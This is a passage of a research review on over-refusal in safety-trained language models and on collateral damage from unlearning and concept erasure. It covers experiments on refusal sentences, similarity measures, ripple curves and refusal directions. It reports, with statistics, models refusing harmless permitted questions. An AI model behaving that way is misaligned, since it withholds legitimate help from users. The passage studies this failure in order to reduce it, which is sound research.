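The separation stage used the harmless half of XSTest as its 250 harmless prompts, so the rise from 66% to 93% on that test partly reflects training on the same prompts. OR-Bench and PHTest had no such overlap with the training, so the rise from 34% to 71% on OR-Bench is better evidence.

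This result supports the similarity hypothesis more strongly than a correlation would. If there were only a correlation, a third factor, such as alarming words, could make requests both more similar to harmful ones and more likely to be refused. The researchers lowered the similarity and kept the refusal training the same, so the improvement must come from something the extra stage did.

The lower similarity may not be what reduced over-refusal, because the stage also showed the model which prompts were harmful and which were not. The middle row of the table partly answers this objection, since adding the same 250 harmless prompts to refusal training as ordinary contrast examples gives a much smaller improvement. The experiment lacks a sham treatment, in which the same 750 prompts would go through the same stage after a random split into two sets. If separating harmful from harmless prompts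 is what matters, over-refusal should stay high under that treatment.

A rival method called Surgical, which alters the model's internal activity after refusal training, did equally well on XSTest and OR-Bench, so lowering similarity is not the only way to get the result. But Surgical reduced the quality of replies more. A language model used as a judge preferred Surgical's replies to those of the model that had only refusal training in 35.7% of comparisons, compared with 45.8% for the model with the separation stage. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* describes another variant, which separates the two kinds of prompt at the final layer during refusal training itself.

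Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, found a different way to change a learner's representations without changing the cases. They trained small two-layer networks on strings of five symbols. The correct answer is the first symbol in one task and the last in the other, and four worked examples show the network which task applies. Some networks were trained on the two tasks equally from the start. Others began with 90% of examples from one task and moved gradually to an even mix.

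The researchers then trained each network to refuse one of the tasks, with the permitted task making up 10% of the examples. Networks with even practice also refused the permitted task at a high rate, especially early in the refusal training, while those with uneven practice seldom did.

This seems to have happened because refusal training built on whichever components a task already used. In the networks with uneven practice, disabling one component reduced accuracy to 2% on one task but left it at 99% on the other. In those with even practice, accuracy fell to 52% and 43%, so both tasks relied on the same component.

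All the networks saw the same kinds of string, so no measure of similarity between the strings could have predicted which networks would over-refuse. The result supports measuring similarity inside the learner, but it comes from tiny networks. Only 22 of the 100 networks with even practice learned both tasks well enough to be compared, while all 100 of the others did, so the two groups may differ in more than how they represent the tasks. This concern is weaker because over-refusal was also associated with shared components across many other training settings, including rare cases where networks with even practice developed separate ones.

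### The refusal sentence and the explanation

The experiments described so far vary the requests or their representations, while Kim and Kim kept the requests the same and varied the replies. A typical training reply to a harmful request has a stock refusal sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim trained models on the sentence alone, the explanation alone, or both.

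| Replies to harmful training requests | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence and explanation | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Sentence only | 48% | 56% | 50% | 31% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80% | 83% | 72% | 72% |

The figures are the shares of harmless XSTest questions each model answered. Each model still complied with at most 8% of harmful requests. Explanations are longer than refusal sentences, but cutting each explanation to its first sentence made little difference, so length isn't the cause.

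The stock refusal sentence makes models answer fewer harmless questions largely because it is the same every time. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 44% of the harmless questions instead of 71%. The phrase has nothing to do with refusing, but it always came before a warning in the safety examples. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of a stock one raised the share of harmless questions answered from 39% to 55%.

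Over-refusal in Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 20% to 61%, even though the model, the harmful requests and the harmless test questions were all the same. Similarity between requests before training was therefore the same too, so it cannot predict how many harmless questions a model will refuse. It might still predict which ones the model will refuse first.

The equation for a single training step allows for this, because the change in output depends on the desired reply as well as on kernel similarity. Answering every harmful request with the same opening sentence makes all the training steps push towards the same words. Less of the effect carries over to a new request when each training request has its own explanation, because the steps then push towards different words.

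Another experiment links the spread of refusal to single words. Five words were common in the 256 harmful requests: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. For each word, the researchers trained a model with the refusal sentence added only to the roughly 51 replies whose requests contained that word, while all other replies were explanations. They then tested the models on harmless questions, 50 containing each of the five words.

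Averaged over the four models, the share of questions answered fell by about 17 percentage points for the word paired with the refusal sentence and by about 6 points for the other four words. The researchers did not choose the words or the requests at random, but because each word served as a comparison for the others, this is one of the clearest demonstrations that refusal spreads to requests that share wording.

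The smaller losses on the other words had no obvious connection to meaning. Just over half of them were on questions about money, whichever word was paired with the refusal sentence. The models also answered questions about money and stealing least often to begin with. These questions may have been the closest to being refused, so a slight general rise in the tendency to refuse would stop the models from answering more of them.

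Kim and Kim also blanked out the words of each prompt one by one and measured how much this changed the model's uncertainty about how to begin its reply. For 79 harmless XSTest prompts, they judged by hand what kind of word mattered most. In Llama-3.1-8B trained on sentences and explanations, the most important word was a risky one, such as "kill", in 48 prompts. In the same model trained on explanations alone, it was never a risky word, and in 78 prompts it carried the meaning of the question. The form of the reply seems to affect which features of a request the model attends to, much as the choice of contrast examples does.

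### Untested predictions about peak shift and typical examples

No published experiment seems to have tested whether refusal training produces peak shift, but a small model would be enough to test it. The experimenter would write questions about household chemicals at five levels of technical detail and check that the model's representations reflect this order before refusal training. Four groups of models would then be trained to refuse harmful requests at level 3. One group would also get harmless contrast examples at level 2 only, another at level 4 only, a third at both levels, and a fourth at neither.

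All the models would then answer new harmless questions at every level. With contrast examples at level 2, Spence's theory predicts the most refusals at level 4, and a rule such as "the more technical, the more dangerous" predicts the most at level 5. Both shifts should reverse direction when the contrast examples are at level 4. A general reluctance to answer technical questions would not reverse, so comparing the two groups would cancel out its effect. The experimenter should record the probability of refusal as well as the refusal rate, and plot every training run separately.

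Dunsmoor and Murphy's experiment suggests that refusal would spread further from bombs to ladders than from ladders to bombs, but this prediction also appears to be untested. A fair test would need as many permitted examples near one kind of question as near the other, because in an exemplar model an imbalance would by itself make the spread unequal. The two sets of refusal examples would also need to be equally varied, because unusual requests tend to differ more from one another and variety can widen the spread of refusal.

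## Experiments that remove knowledge or concepts from models

The refusal experiments tested harmless requests at no more than four distances from the training examples. Unlearning is easier to study over a wider range of distances because researchers can test models on simple facts, where each answer is either right or wrong.

### Loss at 999 distances

Rinberg and colleagues built RippleBench from WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 named the topic of each question, which gave 584 topics, such as anthrax, ricin and gene drives. For each topic, a search program ranked the 1,000 nearest Wikipedia articles. Claude then listed the main facts in each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about those facts, giving 352,961 different questions. The researchers call the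 damage curve a "ripple curve".

For the topic "Influenza B virus", the ten nearest articles include the one on influenza A. Rhinoviruses come between 50th and 100th, and DNA sequencing between 250th and 500th. Beyond 500th, the list includes a European missile-defence project and lists of films. Paid volunteers saw a topic and two of its neighbours. When one neighbour was in the top ten and the other was distant, they chose the nearer one 85% to 97% of the time. When both were distant, they agreed with the ranking no more often than chance, so the ranking separates near topics from distant ones but is of little use for ordering the distant ones.

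The researchers tested eight copies of Llama-3-8B, each treated with a different unlearning method. All eight lost the most accuracy close to the target, and nearly all recovered accuracy with distance from it. The researchers report no second dip at intermediate distances, which counts against the idea that damage peaks at intermediate similarity.

The methods differed in how far the loss of accuracy spread. ELM trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, and the model's accuracy recovered smoothly with distance from that subject. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and TAR also trains the model to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge. Both caused steep losses at every distance, so they seem to impair the model generally, in addition to the effect of similarity.

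The base model made much less difference. Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test of ELM on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and found nearly the same curve each time. The curves for Llama and Zephyr were also close under RMU, a method that pushes the model's representations of the forbidden text in random directions. All four models were instruction-trained and learned mostly from English text, and the target was always the same, so the match may not hold for other models or targets.

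Distance alone cannot predict how the eight methods differ, because the distances came from a separate network and were the same for every method. A developer who has measured a method's curve on one model could use it to forecast the damage in another, but the forecast would also have to specify when training stops. Over eight successive versions of the model, accuracy fell steadily under RMU, but under ELM it dropped sharply and then partly recovered.

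RippleBench's way of assigning distances probably blurs the curves. It measures each question's distance from one topic at a time, but the methods removed knowledge about the whole subject at once. A question therefore appears at about eight different distances on average. An article on measles might rank 600th for ricin but third for smallpox. Suppose unlearning lowers scores by 40 percentage points on questions close to any of the topics and by 5 points on all others. If a tenth of the questions at distance 600 from one topic are close to another, the curve will show a loss of 8.5 points there instead of 5. Sorting each question by its distance from the nearest topic would fix this. The blurring affects all the methods, so it is unlikely to explain why GradDiff and TAR did so much more damage at large distances than ELM.

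### The gap next to the target

Unlearned models did far worse on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on RippleBench questions about the nearest Wikipedia articles, a difference Rinberg and colleagues call the "bomb-next-door" gap. Performance fell much less even on questions about the same topic in a different form, so they conclude that current methods suppress particular wordings rather than the underlying concepts. If they are right, unlearning misses part of its target, even though some of its side effects reach distant subjects.

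The format of the questions could explain part of the gap, because Claude wrote all the RippleBench questions but not the original ones. Claude tended to put the correct answer in the middle of the list, as option C in 44.1% of the questions and option B in 37.6%. A model that knew nothing and always chose C would therefore score 44%, compared with 25% on a four-option test with evenly spread answers.

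This bias distorts the difference between the original and unlearned models' scores when either model is guessing, although Rinberg and colleagues argue that it shouldn't because it affects both models equally. For example, if the original model scores 85% on both tests and the unlearned model always chooses C, the score falls by 60 points on the balanced test but only 41 on RippleBench, even though the model has lost all the relevant knowledge in both cases.

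Many of the generated questions may also be easy to guess. Volunteers who hadn't seen the facts answered 46% to 48% of a selection of them correctly, even though they could say "I don't know" and did so about a quarter of the time. These questions were easier than most, because the researchers had chosen them to suit people without specialist training.

The volunteers' accuracy didn't change much with distance from the target, which suggests that differences in question quality don't cause the slope of the curve. But the volunteers answered only generated questions, so this can't rule out a jump in difficulty between the WMDP-Bio questions and the generated ones. A better test would turn the facts behind the WMDP-Bio questions into new questions in Claude's format. If the loss on these questions were as small as on their neighbours, the cause would be format, not distance.

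The gap is also much smaller when the curve is plotted against cosine similarity instead of rank, because ranking spreads out articles that are almost equally similar to the topic. The gap is therefore weak evidence that damage falls steeply just outside the target. The recovery over the rest of the curve is better evidence of a gradient, because it comes from comparing generated questions with one another.

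### Similarity in the model's own representations

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) measured similarity inside the model that underwent unlearning. It used facts from the public database Wikidata. The facts to keep concerned the same people, places and works as the removed facts, but were at least four links away from them in the database. For example, the model might have to forget which prize a scientist won but keep the scientist's place of birth.

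The researchers then sorted the kept facts by the cosine similarity of their questions to questions about the removed facts. After unlearning, Llama-3-8B gave the right answer an average probability of 0.85 in the least similar quarter (mean cosine 0.48) and 0.75 in the most similar quarter (mean cosine 0.61).

This fits the similarity hypothesis, but the paper doesn't give figures for each quarter before unlearning, so the model may have been less certain of the most similar facts from the start. The average over all the kept facts was 0.916 before unlearning and 0.852 afterwards. If the figures for the quarters come from the same run, the middle two quarters must have averaged about 0.90, which is higher than the figure for the least similar quarter. In that case, either the damage didn't rise steadily with similarity or the quarters began at different levels.

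Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, also found more damage close to the target. They trained models to stop answering questions about particular people, such as the novelist Stephen King. They then measured damage as the drop in overlap between the model's new and original answers to other questions. The damage was greater for questions whose representations were closer to the forget set.

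The paper's distance measure accounts for how the forget set is spread out. If the set's members vary widely along one direction and barely along another, a kept question 2 units from the average in the first direction counts as closer than one 2 units away in the second. This measure separated the forget set from the kept questions better than cosine similarity did.

Xu and colleagues took the representations before the main stage of training, as a forecast requires. The distances changed little after that, by less than 2.8% for 95% of the kept questions, and the rankings of the questions at different stages had a correlation of 0.998.

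The researchers also used the distances to protect vulnerable knowledge by sampling retained examples close to the forget set more often during training. In one version, the closest example was nearly four times as likely to be sampled as an ordinary one, and the extra weight fell to zero beyond the nearest tenth of examples. Scores on related knowledge rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while forgetting hardly changed.

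The similarity hypothesis predicts this improvement, but the study did not test whether giving extra weight to a random tenth of the retained examples would help as much. Some of the gain could therefore come from repeating any set of examples more often.

### Models with separated knowledge

In all these studies, facts close to the target may differ from more distant facts in difficulty or familiarity. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, avoided this problem by changing the model while keeping the texts and unlearning methods the same. They trained six small language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia, and varied how far the models kept biology separate from other subjects.

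To separate the subjects, the researchers reserved a small part of every layer for biology. During the special training, articles on biology changed only the reserved part. The researchers switched that part off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the model learned to work without it. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual. One model had none of this special training, and the others had it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps.

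Three measures of the distance between groups of representations confirmed that biology moved further from the other subjects as the special training increased. But most of the change came between the 40% and 60% models, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of two groups than of six evenly spaced levels.

The researchers then removed biology from every model and compared the side effects at the same level of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology texts, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5. Without this matching, a model could show less damage just because it had forgotten less.

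With two methods, a form of gradient ascent and RMU, the rise in loss on unrelated subjects was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the ordinary one. With a third method, which moves the weights as far as possible from their old values while training on the retained texts, the rise was only 1.3 times smaller, and the margins of error overlapped. One model was an exception under RMU, because it did about as well as the most separated models despite having only 20% of the special training.

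The unlearning methods never trained on medicine, chemistry or earth science, but these subjects are close to biology, and performance on them fell more than on unrelated subjects. The separated models also lost less performance on them under two of the methods, but the results under RMU were less clear.

This is the strongest evidence that overlap inside a model causes collateral damage in unlearning. It is less clear which kind of overlap matters, because the special training both moved the representations apart and assigned biology to its own set of weights. Either change could reduce the damage. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties of the models.

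Kernel similarity covers both possibilities, because it depends on the representations and on which weights a training step changes. Measuring kernel similarity in the six models would show whether it predicts the damage better than the distance between final representations does.

### Deleted images and their neighbours

Image classifiers are small enough to retrain, so Dolgova and Stich could compare unlearned models with ones that had never seen the deleted images. They used gradient ascent and training on random labels to make models unlearn every 9 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With both methods, accuracy fell most for digits whose representations were close to those of the 9s. A shared label can't explain this pattern, because none of those digits were labelled 9.

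A harder test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The researchers deleted half of the training images of couches, then grouped the other images by their cosine similarity to the average deleted couch. Compared with retraining, accuracy and confidence in the correct label fell most in the groups most similar to the deleted couches, for both training images and new ones.

The results for couches show how much an overall score can obscure. The table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

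| Method | All kept images | Kept couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 99.9% | 99.7% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 68.6% | 31.0% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 70.6% | 32.0% |
| Random labels | 94.6% | 88.2% | 73.2% | 50.2% |
| More training on kept images | 94.1% | 95.2% | 79.0% | 58.6% |
| Local teacher | 99.4% | 97.4% | 53.4% | 43.0% |

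Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would differ if the deleted images had never been in the training set, and changes them accordingly. The resulting model has almost the same accuracy as a retrained model across all kept images, but is 25 percentage points less accurate than the retrained model on the kept images of couches.

After gradient ascent, the model's accuracy was 69% on the couch images it was supposed to forget and 67% on those it was supposed to keep, whereas the retrained model scored 47% and almost 100%. Gradient ascent had lowered accuracy across the class instead of making the model forget particular images.

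Further training on the kept images, which includes no push away from the deleted ones, lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on all kept images and 4.5 points on the kept couches. Since this damage wasn't concentrated on the couches, the concentration under the other methods seems to come from trying to remove something, not from further training in general.

Dolgova and Stich replace random labels with a local teacher, a small model trained on the deleted images' closest neighbours. This method did well on the kept couches, but training the small model on random images worked just as well there (97.6%). On new couches, accuracy was 43.0% with the closest neighbours and 37.6% with random images, compared with 49.6% after retraining. Their analysis of retain-set training predicts this pattern, but the difference between the two training methods on new couches is only about as large as the variation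 between runs.

Their method for deciding how many neighbours to use also provides a simple forecast of damage. They copy the original model, take one step of gradient ascent on the deleted images, and measure how much accuracy falls at each level of similarity. Accuracy fell most in the most similar groups, as it did after full unlearning. Unlike comparing representations, the trial step directly measures how the first change to the weights affects other images. It requires no retrained model, so a developer could try the same check before unlearning in a language model.

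### Concepts removed from image generators

Concept erasure changes the weights of a text-to-image generator to stop it from producing certain content, such as violent images or imitations of an artist's style. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured how erasing one concept affected many others. They chose 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. For each concept, the generator Stable Diffusion made 500 images before and after each erasure. An image counted as a success if a separate classifier included the right concept among its five best guesses.

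The erasure trained the generator to respond to the unwanted concept as it would to an empty prompt. Erasing "English springer", a breed of spaniel, reduced the success rate for that breed to zero. It also sharply reduced the rate for the other four breeds, but hardly changed it for most of the vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. Erasing other concepts also affected similar concepts most.

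The two exceptions were "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small structure that holds church bells), whose success rates fell whatever the researchers erased, including the singer Taylor Swift and the painter Van Gogh. Before any erasure, both concepts had success rates of about 60%, while most others were close to 100%. In a later version of Stable Diffusion, the two vulnerable concepts were "bell cote" and "projector".

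A small general impairment could explain this. Suppose the chance of success depends on a score, as the chance of refusal did in the earlier examples, and each erasure lowers every concept's score by 1. A strong concept with a score of 5 would fall from a 99% chance of success to 98%, which would be hard to notice. A weak one with a score of 0.4 would fall from 60% to 35%. The damage would then look local among strong concepts, even though part of it affected every concept. A fair forecast would need each concept's initial strength as well as its similarity to the target.

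Bui and colleagues found that erasing one concept could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. Tversky's account allows for this asymmetry, but some of it may also be due to initial strength, or how well the generator could produce each concept before erasure. Comparing only pairs with equal initial success rates would help to separate the explanations, although two concepts with rates of nearly 100% can still differ in their underlying scores.

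As in refusal training, the choice of replacement affected how far the side effects spread. Teaching the generator to treat "English springer" as "Clumber spaniel", a similar breed, preserved other concepts better than teaching it to treat the prompt as empty or as an unrelated concept. A synonym did the least damage but was also the worst at removing the target. The erased concept was the same in every case, so its similarity to other concepts cannot explain these differences.

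### Broader tests of image generators

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend but much more damage overall. The researchers tested six erasure methods with 5,056 prompts about everyday objects, many with added details, such as "a small red wooden car". Success on concepts that should have survived fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%, depending on the method. It was lowest for the prompts most similar to the erased concept, whether the researchers measured similarity with a separate network or by counting how many details differed.

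An average loss of 24 to 39 percentage points is hard to reconcile with the claim that erasure barely affects distant concepts. The different prompts may be one reason, since a generator may be able to draw a car but struggle to draw one of a particular size, colour and material. The two studies also erased different concepts using different methods. Running both sets of prompts on the same generators after erasure would show how much each difference matters.

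Saha and colleagues also found that erasing "car", which should remove every car, worked less well on prompts that were less similar to the single word, such as those for cars of a particular colour. When they erased a broad concept such as "vehicle", particular vehicles still appeared in more than 80% of cases. An erasure can therefore miss much of its target and still harm concepts outside it, as one would expect if its effect fades with distance from the training prompt and doesn't follow the boundary the developer had in mind.

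One side effect spread instead to other objects in the same prompt. After the researchers erased "couch", a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant. They report that such errors increased by 17% to 26%, depending on the method. The plant does not need to resemble a couch for this to happen, so the similarity between the two objects would be a poor guide to the damage.

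Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, compared several kinds of relationship between concepts. Their benchmark, EraseBench, includes objects that look alike (such as cats and tigers), artists with similar styles, and words that often occur together (such as "sun and moon"). The table shows how often a classifier recognised the related concept after erasure. The last column shows how often the generator still produced the erased object in the look-alike test, so lower is better.

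| Erasure method | Look-alike objects | Similar artists | Paired words | Erased object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 69% | 89% | 87% |
| ESD | 66% | 40% | 71% | 25% |
| UCE | 83% | 61% | 86% | 42% |
| Receler | 65% | 23% | 58% | 8% |
| MACE | 66% | 49% | 71% | 16% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64% | 27% | 65% | 9% |

Erasing one word of a pair harmed the other about as much as erasing an object harmed its look-alikes, and with Receler it did more harm. Visual similarity alone doesn't predict this, since the sun and the moon look quite different. The generator's representations of the two words may be close because the words often appear together, but this can't be tested from the table. The table also has no unrelated concepts for comparison, so it shows damage to related concepts but not how quickly that damage fades as concepts become less related.

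UCE seems the safest method for look-alike objects, but it also left the erased object in 42% of images. It is fairer to compare methods at equal levels of removal. UCE and MACE removed target artists about equally, leaving them at 21% and 20%, but similar artists fell to 61% under UCE and 49% under MACE. As in RippleBench, the method affects the amount of damage even when the target and its neighbours stay the same.

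### How far the results apply to refusal

Unlearning and refusal training both change weights that many inputs share, so refusal training should also tend to do the most damage near its target. The choice of method should also affect the damage. In the refusal experiments, written examples and reinforcement learning produced very different amounts of over-refusal from the same requests, much as the eight unlearning methods produced different curves.

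A wrong refusal is easier to repair than lost knowledge. A different prompt might get an answer from a model that wrongly refuses a question about vaccines, but if unlearning has destroyed the knowledge, the developer has to teach it to the model again.

Refusal may also spread further than loss of knowledge. The same refusal sentence fits almost any question, so a model can start refusing questions about hurricanes without any change in what it knows about them. Unlearning makes the model answer those questions wrongly only if it disturbs the knowledge or the model's ability to use it. Ripple curves could therefore underestimate how far refusals spread. In an extreme example of this spread, the Llama 3 model refused 96% of maths problems after training on harmful requests.

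GONE shows that a model can stop giving useful answers without any change to its weights. One of its baselines only instructed the model to say it didn't know. Llama-3-8B then refused 72% of the time, and its score for facts it should have kept fell from 0.73 to 0.27. The paper's own unlearning method left that score at 0.70 with no refusals. Mistral-7B refused only 8% of the time under the same instruction, and its score fell from 0.65 to 0.61.

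The drop in Llama's score may have little to do with similarity between facts, because an instruction not to answer can apply to every question that follows it. The score is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because it counts overlap with the words of the expected answer. One unlearning method raised it to 0.94, well above the unaltered model's score, probably by changing how the model phrased its answers, since removing some facts shouldn't improve its knowledge of others.

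Xu and colleagues used a method that falls between refusal and removal. They started with a model already trained to refuse questions about the target, then trained it further by rewarding words of refusal on those questions and penalising words that reveal the facts. For questions the model should answer, they reversed the rewards. The damage they found close to the target could therefore be refusals, lost facts or both, and a score based on overlapping words doesn't show which.

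A direct comparison of refusal training and unlearning would use two copies of the same model and one target, such as the biology topics in RippleBench. The experimenter would train one copy to refuse questions about the target and apply unlearning to the other. Both copies would answer the same questions at every distance from the target, and the experimenter would count refusals and wrong answers separately. For each refusal, the experimenter would check which of the four options the model assigned the highest probability. If that option was correct, the model had kept the knowledge and only refused to answer.

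## Measurements inside models

Most of the similarity scores so far compare whole representations, so they reflect every difference between two requests, including differences in language, length and subject. A model may refuse based on a small part of that information, so it could refuse one request and answer another even when the two have a high cosine similarity. To find that part, researchers compare a model's representations of requests it refuses with those of requests it answers.

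### The refusal direction

If each representation is a point in a space, a direction is a way of moving through that space. The usual way to find a direction for refusal is to average the representations of harmful requests, average those of harmless ones, and subtract:

r = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

A request's score is the inner product of its representation with r, after r is scaled to length 1. The score measures how far the representation extends along r, and components perpendicular to r don't affect it.

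*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that in each chat model tested, a single direction in the model's internal activity was enough to control refusal. Adding it made the model refuse harmless instructions. Later work has found more structure in refusal, but the result raised a problem for the similarity hypothesis.

If a model refuses whenever a single score exceeds a threshold, the simplest effect of further refusal training is to lower the threshold. Suppose the model represents each request as two numbers, a chemistry score and a refusal score. A request for a bomb recipe is at (4, 3), a chemistry homework question at (4, 1) and a question about killing weeds at (0, 2). With the threshold at 2.5, the model refuses only the bomb request. If training lowers the threshold to 1.5, the model also refuses the weeds question but still answers the chemistry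 question. Cosine similarity to the bomb request would predict the opposite, since it is 0.92 for the chemistry question and only 0.6 for the weeds question.

If refusal depends on a single score, forbidding a behaviour should make the model less willing to answer in general. It would first start refusing the harmless requests that were already closest to refusal, whatever their subject. The similarity hypothesis instead predicts that the model would first refuse the harmless requests most similar to the forbidden ones, starting with the chemistry question.

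The general shift isn't guaranteed, because training could instead leave the threshold unchanged and move some requests along the direction, such as all those that mention chemicals. Side effects would then depend on similarity even though a single score determined every reply. An experimenter could test which of the two happens by picking harmless requests that had equal refusal scores before training, half of them close to the target and half far from it. A general shift would affect both halves equally.

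Trained models show signs of both a constant push towards refusal and a selective one. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. According to *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026), the output of the feed-forward layers generally pointed towards refusal for harmful and harmless prompts alike, while several parts of the attention layers did so much more strongly for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Over-refusal should rise everywhere if refusal training mainly strengthens the constant push, and for particular kinds of content if it makes attention less selective. Measuring the same components before and after training would help to show which happens.

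### Over-refusal within tasks

Wrong refusals may not lie along the same direction as justified ones. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with five tasks: translating, judging sentiment, answering questions from a supplied text, decoding ciphers and rephrasing. They counted any refusal of a harmless task as over-refusal, even if the text was alarming, such as refusing to judge the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" This label is debatable for some translations, which can pass on dangerous information.

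The researchers used the silhouette score to measure how well the representations formed clusters. A score of 0.45 means that a request's average distance to its own cluster is 45% smaller than its average distance to the nearest other cluster. When the researchers grouped requests by task, the score peaked at 0.45 in layer 12. When they grouped requests within each task by whether the model refused, it peaked in a later layer and reached only 0.17.

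The wrongly refused translations thus lay among the translations that the model completed, not in a separate region with the harmful requests. A forecast based on whole representations at layer 12 would predict that the model answers a refused translation, because that translation most resembles other translations. In terms of Nosofsky's model, the task accounts for most of the distance between requests, but refusal depends on smaller differences, which should get more attention weight.

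Roughly the same direction separated refusals of harmful requests from answered requests in every task. Over-refusals varied along more dimensions, and their average direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction at layer 17.

This part of the study is based on 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment tasks. Maskey and colleagues therefore also ran 3,725 prompts covering 12 tasks. The model wrongly refused 18 of 49 translation prompts and 155 of 645 prompts asking for keywords, but only 1 of 186 asking it to shuffle the words of a sentence. The model could refuse one task and perform another on the same text, so the similarity of the quoted text alone is not enough to predict refusals.

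The researchers also used the larger set to compare three models. For each, they calculated the share of the variation among the directions for different tasks that a single best direction could capture.

| Model | Over-refusal | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67% | 74% |

The clustering by task is a more reliable result than the gap between over-refusal and harmful refusal. The clustering was about as strong in all three models, but the gap was large only in Llama. In Gemma, the average directions for the two kinds of refusal were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, likewise found that the directions for true and false refusals overlap.

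### Distinct directions with similar effects

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than danger, such as when a request is incomplete or assumes the model has a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, calculated a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including one for over-refusals. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety and content policy resembled one another more than they resembled those for missing abilities or unclear requests.

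The directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect on behaviour. The researchers used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of each. Pushing Gemma along any of the 11 directions made it refuse 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. Pushing along the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced refusals about not being human, while the safety directions produced refusals about harm or illegality.

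Distinct directions can act alike when they share a large component. For example, if 11 vectors of length 1 all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, each has a cosine similarity of √(6/11), or about 0.74, with their average. A push along any of them therefore moves the model about 74% as far in the average direction as a push of the same size along the average itself. The rest of each vector can affect the style of the refusal.

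Joad and colleagues found a similar division using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a representation down into a few active features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. The different kinds of refusal shared a small core of features. Many other features, such as one linked to legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few kinds.

Refusal rates so close to 100% leave little room for the directions to differ, although refusals of harmful and harmless prompts also rose together as the researchers increased the strength of the added vector. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception, with a much weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen. A more basic limitation is that the researchers added the same vector to every prompt, which would naturally increase refusals in general. Refusal training could still affect some requests more than others.

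The number of directions also depends on which refusals a study includes and how it separates them. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports several independent directions. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) finds that refusals caused by safety training can behave as if one-dimensional, whereas refusals in other contexts have a more complex geometry. These results are compatible because a single direction can be enough to produce refusal even if other directions would also produce it.

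### Harm signals specific to a category

The shared direction does not show whether the kind of harm matters. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 11 categories of harm in three models. For each category they wrote 100 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful and a harmless version that were alike in topic and form. In one pair, both versions ask for a plan for a hidden indoor growing operation, but the harmful one is for illegal cannabis and the harmless one is for heirloom tomatoes. The average difference within a category's pairs gave a direction v for that category, and pairs from all categories gave a direction g for harm in general.

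The researchers then removed the general part from each category's direction. With g scaled to length 1, what remains is

v − (v · g) g

If v is (3, 4) and g is (1, 0), for example, the remainder is (0, 4), which is at right angles to g.

They added each remainder to the representations of ordinary harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. The remainders for hate and for adult content made the model answer yes far more often, while several others had little effect. The categories ranked almost the same in all three models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. Some remainders also led to refusals, but which ones did so varied more between models, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.80.

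Within each model, categories that raised judgments of harm more also tended to cause more refusals, but there were clear exceptions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate increased judgments of harm by 61 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of instructions. The remainder for illegal activity increased judgments of harm by only 5 points but made it refuse 7%.

Park and colleagues also found that adding a remainder at one layer usually made the representation more similar to the general harm direction in later layers, even though the remainder was at right angles to that direction where they added it. Similarity could therefore cause over-refusal in a model whose refusals mostly depend on one direction, because a harmless request that shares features with a forbidden category could score higher on general harm as the model processes it. However, the researchers added those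 features artificially and needed a stronger push in Qwen to get much effect.

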